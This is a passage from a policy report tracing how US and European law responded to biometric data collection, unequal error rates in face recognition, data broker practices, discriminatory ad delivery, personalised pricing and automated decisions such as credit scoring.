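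The act took effect on October 3, 2008, seven months after the company closed. As with 23andMe's bankruptcy in 2025, the danger was that customers' data would pass to a buyer they had not chosen, and a customer cannot replace a fingerprint as easily as a bank card. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. A private company that collects them must:

- publish a policy on how long it keeps the data, and destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first;
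- tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long;
- obtain the person's written consent.

The company may not sell the data, even with consent. The act also lets people sue a company that violates their rights. They can claim $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. State and local governments, including the police, are exempt, and so are many financial companies.

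The act does not require the software to be accurate or to work equally well for everyone. The shop in the example could get written consent from every customer and still flag seven times as many innocent people from group B.

### From disuse to billion-dollar claims

Hardly anyone used the act until 2015, when Facebook users sued over software that suggested names for the faces in their photographs. Few companies collected biometric data in the early years, and it was unclear whether people could sue if a company broke the rules without causing them further harm. By the mid-2010s many employers were using fingerprint time clocks, which gave lawyers large groups of workers to represent.

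In January 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that people could sue over a violation of the act without showing further harm, in a case about a theme park that had taken a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass. Facebook later paid $650 million to settle its case. In October 2022, in the first jury trial under the act, jurors found that Burlington Northern Santa Fe, the railway that had secretly tested its workers' genes, had collected drivers' fingerprints without proper consent. The judge awarded 45,600 drivers a total of $228 million, and the parties later settled for $75 million.

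In February 2023 the same court ruled that every scan was a separate violation. A worker who clocks in and out 250 days a year makes 2,500 scans in the five years that a claim can cover, which at $1,000 each comes to $2.5 million. The defendant, the restaurant chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. The judges suggested that the legislature look at the problem.

In August 2024, Illinois limited each person to one award for repeated scans of the same kind by the same company. The worker's claim fell from $2.5 million to $1,000, or $5,000 if the employer was reckless. A federal appeals court has since applied the limit to older cases, and experts expect settlements to shrink, according to Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026).

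Very large groups can still claim billions of dollars. *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) reports that the suit could be worth up to $32.5 billion and that a federal appeals court has declined to hear Apple's challenge to the suit's class-action status. That sum equals $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people.

The same appeals court threw out a settlement with Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from photographs on the internet. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges called the settlement's benefits "meager" and wanted evidence that a representative of the nationwide class had agreed to it.

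### Texas and Washington

Texas and Washington also regulate how companies collect biometric data, but their main biometric laws leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law dates from | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Before collection | Written notice and written consent | Notice and consent | Notice, plus consent or a way to prevent later commercial use |
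| Who can sue | Individuals | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Penalty | $1,000 or $5,000 per person | Up to $25,000 per violation | Consumer protection penalties |
| First major case | 2015, Facebook | 2022, Meta | No prominent case |

Texas did not enforce its biometric law for about thirteen years. The state then sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, and obtained $1.4 billion in 2024, more than twice what Facebook had paid in Illinois. An attorney general can enforce such a law forcefully, but Texans had to wait until one chose to do so.

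Washington's 2017 biometrics law is weaker. It excludes data generated from photographs and video, so much of face recognition falls outside it, and it exempts some security uses. The state's 2023 law on health data also covers biometrics and lets individuals sue.

### Evidence of unequal error

Researchers have observed for more than thirty years that face recognition is less accurate for some groups, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In a 2011 study, Western software recognized white faces more accurately than East Asian faces, while East Asian software did the reverse.

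The problem became widely known in 2018 through *Gender Shades*, a study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and labeled each person by skin tone and gender. They then tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women, but at most 1 percent of lighter-skinned men.

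The study measured how well software guessed people's gender, not how often it matched a face to the wrong person. That July, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification by using Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with a collection of mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of them people of color. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 percent when it should have used 99 percent for police work, and that the choice of mugshots could have skewed the result. The ACLU answered that Amazon had set an unsafe default.

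In December 2019 NIST published a much larger test of 189 algorithms from 99 developers. It used about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, taken from mugshots, visa and immigration applications, and border crossings. With many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common among people from East Asia and from West and East Africa than among people from Eastern Europe. Women had more false matches than men. But several algorithms from China did well on East Asian faces, and some search algorithms showed no measurable difference in false matches between groups.

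Overall accuracy has improved quickly since then, but large relative gaps remain. The Federation of American Scientists analysed NIST results from March 2025 and found that the top-performing algorithm had a false-match rate of about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65. Across the ten best performers, the rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men.

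The most extreme ratios are the least reliable, because they compare small groups. NIST also uses country of birth as a stand-in for race, and mislabelled photographs from one country can look like false matches. The chief scientist of a leading face recognition company told the Federation that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to 1.5 times. But NIST's photographs are good quality, and there is some evidence that gaps widen when recognition is harder, as with the surveillance images police often use.

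In a June 2026 talk, Grother showed results for one algorithm comparing men aged 20 to 35 at a fixed threshold. In the comparisons he highlighted, the false match rate ranged from about one in 24,000 to about one in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

British test results published in December 2025 covered facial recognition software that police were already using for some 25,000 searches a month. In certain circumstances, a search wrongly returned a candidate for 0.04 percent of white people, 4 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The rate was 9.9 percent for Black women and 0.4 percent for Black men.

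Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to use this system despite its known bias, because a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects. Testers of its planned replacement found settings with no significant variation between groups (Home Office, *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm*, 2025). That is encouraging if the police use those settings.

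### Wrongful arrests and Rite Aid

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 after software matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of a shoplifter. Newspapers published the first account of a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition in the United States when they reported his case that June. Police in New Jersey had already arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 over another false match, but the press did not report his case until December 2020.

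The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests involving face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen. Both figures are minimums, since suspects do not always learn that software picked them out. It is also hard to calculate an error rate. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in their first five years of using it, but nobody has published how many were mistakes.

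The harm can be severe even when the person is eventually cleared. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. A white grandmother in Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She lost her home, and in September 2026 she sued the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*.

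Victims have relied mainly on general law, particularly the constitutional ban on arrests without sufficient grounds. Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024, and the city agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI conclusion. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he allowed a man whom police had wrongly jailed for cheque fraud to sue the detective. These victims do not have to prove discrimination, but a successful claim does not oblige the police to use software that works equally well for everyone.

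The main case against a company concerns the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to look for shoplifters. Staff followed, confronted and expelled customers because of false matches, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl. Rite Aid placed the system mainly in non-white neighbourhoods, and false alerts were more common in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities. Reuters exposed the programme in July 2020.

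In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores for five years. The commission didn't need a new statute, because it already had the power to act against unfair business practices. It still acted only more than three years after the exposé and eleven years after Rite Aid first used the system. The order applies only to Rite Aid.

### City bans and state rules

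Cities moved faster than states or Congress. San Francisco banned its police and other city departments from using face recognition in May 2019, before the first wrongful arrest involving the technology became public. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed that summer, and Boston in June 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further that September by also banning private businesses from using face recognition in places open to the public.

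Some governments soon loosened their bans. New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020, but in July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the city council allowed it for investigating serious offences. Virginia largely prohibited local police from using the technology in 2021 and permitted it again a year later.

Virginia's new law added a rule to limit bias. Police may use only software that finds at least 98 percent of true matches in NIST tests and whose performance varies little by race, skin tone or sex. But the 98 percent figure measures how often the software recognises the right person, and the largest gaps between groups are in false matches.

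Washington State had already passed a law in March 2020 that dealt with unequal errors directly. Since July 2021, companies that supply face recognition to state and local agencies have had to let others test it for unfair differences in performance between groups, and to plan to correct any serious ones. The law does not apply to shops, so it would not have helped Rite Aid's customers.

### Federal bills

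Since 2019, Congress has considered bills on consent to face recognition and on police use of it. In March 2019, senators introduced a bill that would have required companies to get consent before collecting and sharing face recognition data (Biometric Update's *U.S. Congress moves to regulate facial recognition technology*), but it did not pass.

Democrats proposed a moratorium on federal use of face recognition in June 2020, the same week as Boston's ban, according to MediaPost's *New Bill Would Prohibit Government From Using Facial-Recognition Technology*. They reintroduced it in 2021, 2023 and September 2026. The latest version would stop federal agencies from using face recognition and similar technologies until Congress passed a law allowing them. It would also let individuals sue and withhold some grants from states and cities without a similar moratorium, according to IANS's *US Congresswoman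 reintroduces bill to curb federal use of facial recognition* (2026). Its sponsors cite a mobile face recognition app that immigration officers use.

A narrower bill would regulate police use of face recognition instead of stopping it, with sections on logging searches and testing for accuracy and bias. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the current version in July 2025, and LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Act of 2025* (2025) lists it as pending in committee.

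By December 2026 the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on face recognition, while the European Union had banned some uses of biometrics. In New York City, advocates were pressing for new limits on face and voice scans in businesses and homes (Guerrero, 2026, *Fearing Threat to Immigrants, Advocates Push for New Regulations on Facial Recognition*).

### Why the Illinois law is not a negative lag

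The dates look very different for consent and for unequal errors.

| | Collection without consent | Unequal errors and their consequences |
|---|---|---|
| First use | Early 2000s | 2001 |
| Documented harm | None before the 2008 law, only the risk of a sale | 2020 (unequal error widely known from 2018) |
| First bill | 2008 (state), 2019 (federal) | By 2019 (city), by 2020 (state and federal) |
| First state law | 2008 | 2020 (Washington, government use) |
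| First national law | None | None |
| In force | October 2008 (Illinois) | July 2021 (Washington) |
| First major enforcement | 2015 | 2023 (Rite Aid, general law) |
| Main remaining gap | Governments, most states | Private users, most states |

Illinois legislators passed the 2008 act to protect fingerprints from a bankrupt company's creditors, and it applies in the same way to every group. If a shop in Illinois scans a woman's face without written consent and wrongly flags her as a thief, she can claim $1,000 for the missing consent, however well or badly the software recognises people like her. She has no claim under the act over the false match itself if she signed a consent form. A forecaster who took the act as the first law on biometrics and the reports of 2020 as the first documented harm would calculate a lag of minus twelve years, and would mistake the act for a rare case of legislators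 preventing discrimination before it happened.

Washington's 2020 law is a better end point for measuring how long the law took to address unequal errors. It came two years after *Gender Shades* and a few months before the first reported wrongful arrest. People elsewhere were still waiting for a national law in December 2026, eight years after the study and six years after the arrest was reported.

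## Data brokers and targeted advertising, 2005 to 2026

A data broker collects personal information about people who are not its customers and sells it to other companies. Many buyers use it to decide who sees an advertisement or a special offer. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them so, but someone who is never shown the lender's best offer has no refusal to ask about.

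### How brokers make lists and scores

Data brokers gather information from public records, shops, websites and other brokers, and some also ask people directly. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A Review of the Data Broker Industry* (2013), a staff report on nine companies, describes a survey that the broker Epsilon mailed to about 36 million American households every January. The survey offered coupons and a chance to win $10,000, and asked whether anyone in the household had depression, Parkinson's disease or other illnesses. About 5.2 million households replied. Equifax, which sells marketing data as well as credit reports, gave the committee a list of about 75,000 kinds of information in its system.

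The broker then infers details it is missing. It may put someone who buys allergy tablets on a list of people with allergies. It can also build a "look-alike" model. If surveys show that parents in a certain ZIP code often drive large cars, the broker can list parents there who never answered a survey as likely drivers of large cars.

Data brokers sell lists of people who share a trait, and they add details to the lists that companies keep of their own customers. They also sell scores that predict behaviour. Experian's ChoiceScore, for example, helped marketers find people who made little use of banks. Experian counted widows, recent legal immigrants and military personnel among them.

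### Where the credit reporting law stops

ChoicePoint, which Equifax spun off in 1997, sold personal information to more than 50,000 businesses. In February 2005 it disclosed that thieves posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought people's records. Fox News reported that the company had known for over four months. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said the breach affected more than 163,000 people and led to at least 800 identity thefts.

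The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 already covered part of what ChoicePoint sold, because the records included credit histories and the thieves had no lawful purpose for obtaining them. In 2006 the company agreed to pay a $10 million civil penalty, then the largest in the FTC's history, and $5 million to compensate victims. The case concerned fraud rather than discrimination, but it brought data brokers to Congress's attention.

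That act covers data only if it is used, expected to be used or collected for a decision about credit, insurance, employment or similar matters, so most marketing data falls outside it. The act can therefore apply when a broker sells a fact about a person for one purpose, but not when the same fact is sold for another.

The website Spokeo combined data from social networks and other sources into profiles that could include a person's ethnicity, religion and hobbies. The FTC alleged that Spokeo marketed these profiles to recruiters from 2008 to 2010 for screening job applicants. In 2010, Spokeo changed its terms to state that it was not a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act's term for a regulated seller. But IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, noted that Spokeo did nothing about users who had already registered. Spokeo paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle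 the case.

A more careful broker can advertise its data only for marketing and forbid buyers by contract to use it for eligibility decisions. The contracts the Senate staff reviewed had such clauses. If a buyer ignores the clause, the person it turns away is unlikely to find out, and the broker can say it never expected such a use.

Another method is to sell averages. The act restricts the use of an individual's credit score for marketing, so Experian and Equifax sold credit statistics for groups such as neighbourhoods. Suppose a nurse with an excellent score of 780 lives where the median is 590. A bank that uses the neighbourhood median to choose who sees ads for its low-rate credit card will pass her over, and an expensive lender may target her. If most of her neighbours are Black, the effect is much like that of the ZIP code ratings in the 1980 Amoco case.

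### The inquiries of 2013 and 2014

In 2007 the New York Times reported that the data broker InfoUSA had sold lists of people to criminals who then defrauded the elderly. One of the lists, "Suffering Seniors", was of people with cancer or Alzheimer's disease. This is an early documented case of brokers' lists being used against people because of a shared trait, although the harm was theft rather than the denial of work or credit.

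Senator Jay Rockefeller opened the Senate inquiry in October 2012. Its staff report, published in December 2013, listed products called "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers", "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Credit Crunched: City Families". At a hearing that month, privacy groups told senators that companies were selling lists of rape victims, AIDS patients and older people with dementia, according to Time's *Private Data-Collection Firms Get Public Scrutiny*.

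The staff had no evidence that the nine companies were selling the lists of financially vulnerable people for improper purposes. But Acxiom, Experian and Epsilon, three of the largest, refused to name their customers, so the inquiry did not establish how buyers used the lists. Brokers argued that their lists helped people hear about products they might want, and that the industry could regulate itself.

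In May 2014 the FTC published its own study of nine brokers and asked Congress to consider legislation (FTC 2014). Two of the marketing categories it found, "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers", contained many Latinos and African Americans with low incomes. The agency also warned that an insurer could treat the people on a list of "Biker Enthusiasts", compiled to sell motorcycles, as bad risks.

The FTC wanted a central website where people could find brokers, see their data and opt out of its use for marketing. It also wanted to require companies to name the broker when they used its data to limit someone's ability to complete a transaction. These proposals were mostly about transparency. EPIC, a privacy group, objected in *FTC Report on Data Brokers Fails to Address Consumer Privacy Concerns* (2014) that they failed to deal with profiling and scoring.

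### Two decades of federal bills

Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate data brokers in March 2005, weeks after ChoicePoint's announcement. Rockefeller and Senator Edward Markey proposed the Data Broker Accountability and Transparency Act in February 2014, three months before the FTC's report, and Markey reintroduced it in 2015 and 2017. A 2022 bill would have created a national system for people to delete their data from every broker at once, but neither it nor the earlier bills became law.

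The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill, would have done more about discrimination than any other. It would have created a registry of data brokers and banned uses of personal data that denied people equal access to goods or services because of race, sex, disability and some other characteristics. A House committee approved it 53 to 2, but the full House never voted on it. California's leaders opposed it because it would have overridden much of their state's privacy law, and the chair of the responsible Senate committee considered its enforcement too weak. The sponsors of a successor bill removed its civil rights section before the House committee was due to vote on it in June 2024, and the committee cancelled the session.

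Congress moved much faster on national security. On March 5, 2024, two House members introduced a bill to stop brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or to companies those countries control. The House passed it 414 to 0 that month. President Biden signed it as part of a larger package on April 24, seven weeks after it was introduced, and it took effect in June. The law does not stop brokers from selling the same data to American landlords.

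The CFPB tried to reach the domestic trade through the 1970 act. The CFPB's *Protecting Americans From Harmful Data Broker Practices (Regulation V)* (2024), a proposed rule published that December, would have changed the test in three ways:

- If anyone who received the data used it to decide on eligibility, the sale would count as a credit report, whatever the seller had intended.
- A seller would be judged by the uses it *should* have expected as well as those it did expect.
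- Information about a person's credit history, credit score, debt payments or income would generally count, even if sold for marketing.

Under the first change, the act would cover a company that sold data on people's travel preferences for advertising if a buyer used the data to approve or refuse loans. Earlier FTC staff guidance had suggested that a seller could avoid coverage if it took reasonable precautions and could not have foreseen the use.

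The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew the proposal on May 15, 2025, five months after publishing it. Its withdrawal notice (2025) stated that the rule did not match the bureau's current reading of the act and that commenters had questioned the legal authority for it. CDIA (2025), the credit bureaus' trade association, welcomed the decision and argued that the rule had contradicted the act's plain text. That objection is strongest against the first change, which would have made sellers answerable for uses they had forbidden and could not foresee. It is weaker against the second, since a seller that deliberately avoids learning what its buyers do has little basis for claiming it could not foresee those uses.

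### Registration and deletion in the states

Vermont passed the first state law on data brokers in May 2018. Since January 2019, brokers that handle Vermonters' data have had to register each year, pay $100, and state whether people can opt out. The law also forbids anyone to acquire or use brokered data for the purpose of unlawful discrimination, including in jobs and housing. This gives tenants little new protection, because it covers only discrimination that another law already prohibits, and only if discrimination was the buyer's purpose. A landlord who buys a neutral score that happens to exclude more Black applicants does not clearly violate it.

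California passed a registration law in 2019, and Texas and Oregon followed in 2023. In October 2023 California also passed the Delete Act, which required the state's privacy agency, now known as CalPrivacy, to build a single system for deletion requests. Previously, people had to write to each broker separately (California Governor's Office, 2026). The new system, called DROP, opened to the public on January 1, 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on August 1.

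DROP works by comparing codes. The agency converts details such as an email address into a "hash", a string of characters that is always the same for a given address but is hard to convert back. At least once every 45 days, each broker downloads the list of hashes, converts its own records the same way, deletes matching records and reports the result. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow* describes newly passed legislation that shortens the cycle to 30 days.

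A broker that ignores requests risks a fine of $200 per request per day. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg calculates that a broker could be fined $45 million for leaving 5,000 matching requests unprocessed for 45 days. More than 580 brokers had registered by July 2026, according to CalPrivacy (2026). The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that people had submitted over 475,000 requests by August, a number equal to about 1.2 percent of California's population.

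So far the agency has mainly punished brokers for failing to register on time. SalesIntel, a Virginia broker with more than 200 million professional contacts, had to pay $36,400 (CalPrivacy, 2026). In August 2026 the agency ordered LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, to pay $116,490, partly because it had demanded partial Social Security numbers from people who wanted to opt out. According to CalPrivacy (2026), this case was the first against a broker to also rely on California's general privacy law.

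### Facebook's housing advertisements

Facebook let advertisers choose who would see their advertisements, using categories it inferred from people's activity. Until 2018 it also offered categories supplied by brokers such as Acxiom and Experian. In October 2016 ProPublica journalists Julia Angwin and Terry Parris Jr. bought an advertisement aimed at people looking for a home. They excluded users to whom Facebook had assigned an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "ethnic affinity". Facebook approved the advertisement within 15 minutes.

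Congress had outlawed such advertising 48 years earlier in the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which forbids publishing a housing advertisement in any medium that indicates a preference based on race. In November 2016, Facebook promised to stop advertisers from using the ethnic categories for housing, jobs and credit. A year later, ProPublica tested Facebook again by submitting dozens of rental advertisements that excluded groups such as Black people, Jews and Spanish speakers from seeing them, and Facebook approved them all.

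ProPublica's tests showed that the tools permitted discrimination, but not how many landlords had used them to discriminate. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, sued Facebook in March 2018. Facebook argued that a 1996 law protected it from liability for what other people publish on its service. The plaintiffs replied that Facebook had created the categories itself and invited advertisers to use them. The parties settled in March 2019, before the court ruled. Facebook agreed to create a separate system for housing, job and credit advertisements, in which advertisers could not target people by age, sex or ZIP code. In 2023 a federal appeals court rejected Facebook's use of the same defence in another case about the tools.

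Nine days after that settlement, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act. The department challenged the targeting tools and also made the newer allegation that Facebook's own software discriminated in selecting which members of an advertiser's audience would see the ad.

The software runs an auction each time it has a space to fill, and factors in how likely the user is to respond. Suppose a landlord offers $1 per click and selects equal numbers of men and women. If the software predicts that 3 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women will click, showing the advertisement to a man is worth three cents and showing it to a woman is worth one. When rival advertisers are offering two cents for each space, only men will see the landlord's advertisement, although the landlord did not request this.

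In April 2019, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues published *Discrimination through Optimization*, an experiment on how Facebook's delivery system affects who sees an advertisement. They bought sets of advertisements and gave those in each set the same audience and budget, so that any difference in who saw them had to come from the delivery system. Facebook reported viewers' sex and region but not their race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to build audiences in which the Black voters lived in some regions and the white voters in others. They could then use the regional figures to count viewers of each race. They repeated tests with the regions reversed, in case location explained the result.

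The job advertisements covered eleven kinds of work. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi jobs. Housing advertisements with identical targeting also reached different racial mixes.

One test helped to explain the skew. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures almost completely transparent, so that people saw a blank image but software could still read it. The audiences were still skewed, which means the system was reacting to the picture and not just learning from people's clicks. The experiment is strong evidence that skew can arise without the advertiser intending it. It does not measure how skewed the average real job or housing advertisement was, because the researchers wrote and paid for the advertisements they tested.

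The Justice Department took over the government's case and settled it in June 2022 with Facebook's parent company, Meta. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act and about half a minute of its revenue that year. The more important term required Meta to change how it delivers housing advertisements. Its new system compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, and adjusts later auctions to narrow the difference. The settlement required Meta to reduce the difference by sex to 10 percent or less for 91.7 percent of the housing advertisements covered by the end of 2023, and to do the same by estimated race for 81 percent of them. The court's supervision was due to last until June 2026.

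No legislature had to pass a new law, because a general law, the 1968 ban on discriminatory housing advertising, was in force decades before the harm. The legislative lag is therefore negative, but enforcement still took five years and eight months from ProPublica's first test to the government's settlement. That result also depended on the advertisements being for housing, since advertisements for most other products are not covered by an equivalent ban.

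### Prices set from personal data

Sellers can also use personal data to charge people different prices. In 2012 the Wall Street Journal reported that prices on some office supply websites depended partly on where the customer seemed to be. In 2015 ProPublica found that the test preparation company Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's ZIP code. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be quoted a higher price. The company replied that its prices reflected regional costs and competition, and the figures do not show that it set out to charge Asian families more. *Griggs* addressed this kind of disparate impact in employment, but its rule does not cover the price of tutoring.

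In May 2025, New York passed the first state law requiring businesses to disclose when they use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price. They must display the words "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data". The state attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation. A retailers' association sued, arguing that the law forced shops to make a misleading statement, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October, and the law took effect on November 10, 2025.

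Customers learn from the notice that personal data affected the price, but not which data or whether other people paid less. A customer who suspects discrimination would still need to see other people's prices to check. In January 2026 Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, proposed going further by banning food shops from using personal data to charge individual customers more.

### What registration and deletion leave undone

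| | Sale of personal data by brokers | Discriminatory housing advertisements online | Prices set from personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | By the 1970s | By 2016 | By 2012 |
| Documented harm | 2005 (fraud), 2007 (lists of vulnerable people) | 2016 | 2015 |
| First bill | 2005 (federal) | General law | By 2025 (state) |
| First state law | 2018 | General laws | 2025 |
| First national law | 2024 (foreign sales only) | 1968 (general law) | None |
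| In force | 2019 (Vermont), 2024 (foreign sales) | 1968 | November 2025 (New York) |
| First major enforcement | 2006 (credit reporting law) | 2019 (private), 2022 (government) | No prominent case |
| Main remaining gap | Discriminatory use of lists and scores | Most products other than housing, jobs and credit | Disclosure only, most states |

Vermont passed its data broker law 13 years after the ChoicePoint breach and 11 years after the report on InfoUSA. By December 2026, 21 years after the breach, the United States still had no general federal law on data brokers. These figures understate how slowly legislatures have addressed discrimination, because the state laws mainly give people information about brokers and some control over their data. They do little to stop a buyer from using the data to treat people unequally.

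California's data broker registry requires brokers to disclose whether they collected data on matters such as citizenship, union membership or sexual orientation. Brokers can be fined $200 for each day that an entry is wrong. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) lists the recipients they must report, including governments, foreign actors, police and developers of generative AI. The list omits landlords, employers and lenders, the buyers whose decisions matter most for discrimination.

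Deletion protects people from some uses of their own records, but the Delete Act exempts information covered by the credit reporting law and does not apply to data a company collects from its own customers. Facebook, for example, did not need a broker to guess its users' ethnic affinity. Deletion also cannot stop a company from judging someone by other people's data. If the nurse in the earlier example has every broker erase her file, her neighbourhood's median score will still be 590, and the bank can still leave her street off its list.

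## European rules on automated decisions, 1978 to 2026

American laws on data brokers mostly regulate who may hold a person's data. European law also regulates the decisions made with such data, beginning in 1978, when France restricted decisions that rely on a computer-generated profile of someone's character. French legislators were not responding to any documented discrimination by such systems, so the French law is the clearest case of a law that came before the harm. But 45 years passed before the European Union's highest court ruled on how the principle applies to credit scores.

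### The French law

France's *Act 78-17 of 6 January 1978* followed a public outcry in 1974 over a government plan to link official files on citizens through a single identification number. Section 2 bars courts from basing any judgement of a person's conduct on automatic processing that describes the person's profile or personality. Public authorities and private companies may use such processing, but may not base a decision *solely* on it. Section 3 lets people learn and dispute both the data and the logic behind an automated result used against them.

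Suppose a French bank in 1985 refuses everyone who scores below 88 points. A refusal is illegal if nobody looks at the application, but legal if a loan officer reads it and agrees with the score. Every later version of the rule has kept the word "solely", which preserves this loophole.

The act created an independent commission to supervise data processing, and Lanna (2026), in *France*, describes its provisions as the country's first standards for public algorithms. The act's chapter on criminal penalties does not mention Section 2, but anyone who recorded a person's race, religion, politics or union membership on a computer without express consent risked one to five years in prison. This restriction protected people from dangerous files, but it also made disparate impact hard to detect, because a bank that does not know its applicants' race cannot easily check whether its score excludes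 one group more than another.

### Article 15 of the 1995 directive

Only a few countries, including Portugal and Spain, copied the French rule before the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in October 1995. The directive gave member states three years to pass national laws implementing it. *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) reports that the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, worried that institutions might judge people by their "data shadow" without letting them take part in the decision, and that officials might defer to a computer because its results looked objective.

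Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions. Bygrave identifies four conditions, all of which had to be met:

1. Somebody had to make a decision about a person. Advice or preparation might not count.
2. The decision had to have legal effects or significantly affect the person. The Commission thought that choosing who received an advertising brochure was too trivial. Bygrave argued that charging some website visitors more than others could qualify.
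3. The decision had to rest solely on automated processing. On Bygrave's reading, an employee who approved the computer's result without actively assessing it did not make the decision a human one.
4. The processing had to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. A bank's computer could refuse someone cash because the account was empty, but a refusal based on an analysis of the customer's payment history was covered.

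There were two main exceptions. A company could automate a decision about a contract if it granted the person's request, or if it offered safeguards such as a chance to give their point of view. A national law could also authorise automated decisions if it protected people's interests. In 1992 the Commission had said that a lender could approve loans automatically, but that a person should study the applications that scored badly. It had also said that an employer should not reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test.

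Bygrave compared the right to a house of cards, because it did not apply unless every condition was met. Member states also did not have to ban these automated decisions. Belgium did, while Norway only let people object to them. Someone who objected successfully could make the company review the factors behind a decision, but could not make it change them.

The rule also had little to regulate at first. Bygrave thought in 2000 that such fully automated decisions were still far from widespread. By the time they became common, companies had a well-established answer to the rule, that a person made the final decision.

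### What Article 22 changed

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016. The regulation replaced the directive and has applied directly in every member state since May 25, 2018. Article 22 is the GDPR's version of the French rule.

| | Article 15 (1995) | Article 22 (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, evaluating personal aspects | Solely automated, including profiling |
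| Effect on the person | Legal or significant | Legal or similarly significant |
| Contract exception | Request granted, or safeguards offered | Automation *necessary* for the contract, with safeguards |
| Legal exception | Authorised by a law with safeguards | Authorised by EU or national law with safeguards |
| Consent exception | None | Explicit consent, with safeguards |
| Safeguards | For example, a chance to give one's view | For contracts and consent, at least a human review, a chance to give one's view and a right to contest the decision |
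| Sensitive data, such as race or health | No separate rule in the article | Generally barred, except with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest |

The regulation's preamble gives two examples of the decisions covered: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. It also calls for measures to prevent discriminatory effects, but a preamble does not create duties by itself.

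A committee of the European Parliament wanted the rule to cover profiling based "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, which would have made the rule harder to avoid by adding a brief human check. The final text kept only "solely". Mendoza and Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, found Article 22 stronger than its predecessor on paper but doubted it would have much effect in practice.

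### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay. In January 2014 Germany's highest civil court held that SCHUFA's scoring fell outside the German version of Article 15. According to Mendoza and Bygrave, the court reasoned that the score only helped to prepare a decision, which a person then made.

A woman identified in court papers as OQ challenged the agency under the new regulation. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden,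 which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

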